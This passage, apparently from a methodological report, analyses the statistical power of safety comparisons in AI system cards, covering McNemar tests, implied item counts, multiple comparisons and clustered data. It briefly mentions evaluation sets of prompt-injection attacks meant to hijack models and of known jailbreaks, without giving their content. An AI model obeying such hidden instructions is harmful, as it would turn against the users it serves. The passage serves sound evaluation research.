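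*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads the output of common evaluation programs. Its standard power formula treats the two models as independent, so it gives about twice as many shared items as the running example needs. A simulation option allows for items that are hard for both models. However, its correlation setting is the share of items whose results are linked by difficulty, not the ρ used here, and Chandrahas describes it as only indicative. The library's McNemar test uses an exact calculation for fewer than 25 flips and a continuity correction otherwise. Both are stricter than the ordinary McNemar test, so using the library's test requires about 200 items on top of the 2,041.

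### What system cards disclose

Developers publish their safety comparisons in system cards, which usually give too little information to work out what the tests could have detected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is unusually clear about its method. It compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight kinds of disallowed content and tests each difference for significance with an exact paired McNemar test. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse on two of them, gore and sexual content. OpenAI calls the results on the other six "comparable", meaning not significantly different.

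The asterisks in the results table are hard to interpret because the table doesn't give the number of items. The share of safe answers fell by 5.1 points on sexual content, which has an asterisk, and by 7.7 points on hate (from 90.4% to 82.7%), which doesn't. The hate set may be smaller, or more of its items may have flipped in both directions. An exact test needs a net change of at least six items to reach significance, so the sexual content set must have at least about 115 items.

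Readers can infer the number of items for extremism. Every rate below 100% that OpenAI gives for this category, in this card and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), equals a whole number of items out of 53 after rounding. If the set has 53 items, GPT-5.3 Instant answered all of them safely and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. For the comparison to have 80% power, the true violation rate would have to rise from zero to about 14.5%. "Comparable" in this row can therefore describe regressions that most people would consider severe.

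The same card reports that the share of unsafe messages in simulated conversations about emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI says the rise was not statistically significant. Messages in the same conversation are related, and a large number of messages may come from only a few independent conversations. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and says it will investigate the disparity.

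The GPT-5.6 card reports similar performance to earlier models on difficult prompts, except on gore, but does not name a statistical test. The gore rates are consistent with a set of 65 items, on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave six fewer safe answers than GPT-5.5. In an exact paired test, a net change of six is significant only if no item improved. If 20% to 30% of such items change between safe and unsafe from one model to the other, a set of this size can reliably detect only a rise of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers.

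OpenAI's forecast of behaviour in ordinary use is far more sensitive. OpenAI replayed past conversations with both models and compared the violation rates using a two-sided Fisher exact test, a test for separate groups, at a 10% significance level. The rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, which was statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't state the number of conversations next to this result, but a difference that small would be significant only with roughly 80,000 or more per model. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 185,000 per model.

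OpenAI did not correct for multiple comparisons. With ten categories and no real changes, testing each at the 10% level gives a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. Accepting that risk is defensible when choosing what to investigate, because it raises power where violations are rarest. But a significant result at this level is weak evidence that any one category has changed.

OpenAI discloses more sample sizes in the Astra card. One test of whether hidden instructions can hijack the model uses 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. If those were unrelated items with a flip rate of 2.6%, they could detect a rise of about 1.1 points, nearly as small as the one in the running example. But many attacks aim at the same harmful behaviour, so the smallest detectable rise is larger than that. Another test replays more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which is enough to detect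 a doubling in a rate of about 4 in 10,000 if the two models' results are treated as independent. OpenAI calls the regression on hateful images not statistically significant, but doesn't name the test or give the number of items in the card.

The Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for its set of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives harmless-response rates with ± values. A reader can estimate the sample size from such figures if the card defines the ±. A rate of 98% ± 0.3 points implies about 8,400 independent answers if the range is a 95% interval, but only about 2,200 if it is one standard error.

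Separate intervals for the two versions don't give the uncertainty in the difference when both answer the same items. In the running example, combining them as though the versions were independent would overstate the standard error of the difference by 37%. Publishing the number of items in each category, along with how many were newly unsafe and how many were newly safe, would solve this. Where items are related, readers would also need the number of independent requests or conversations.
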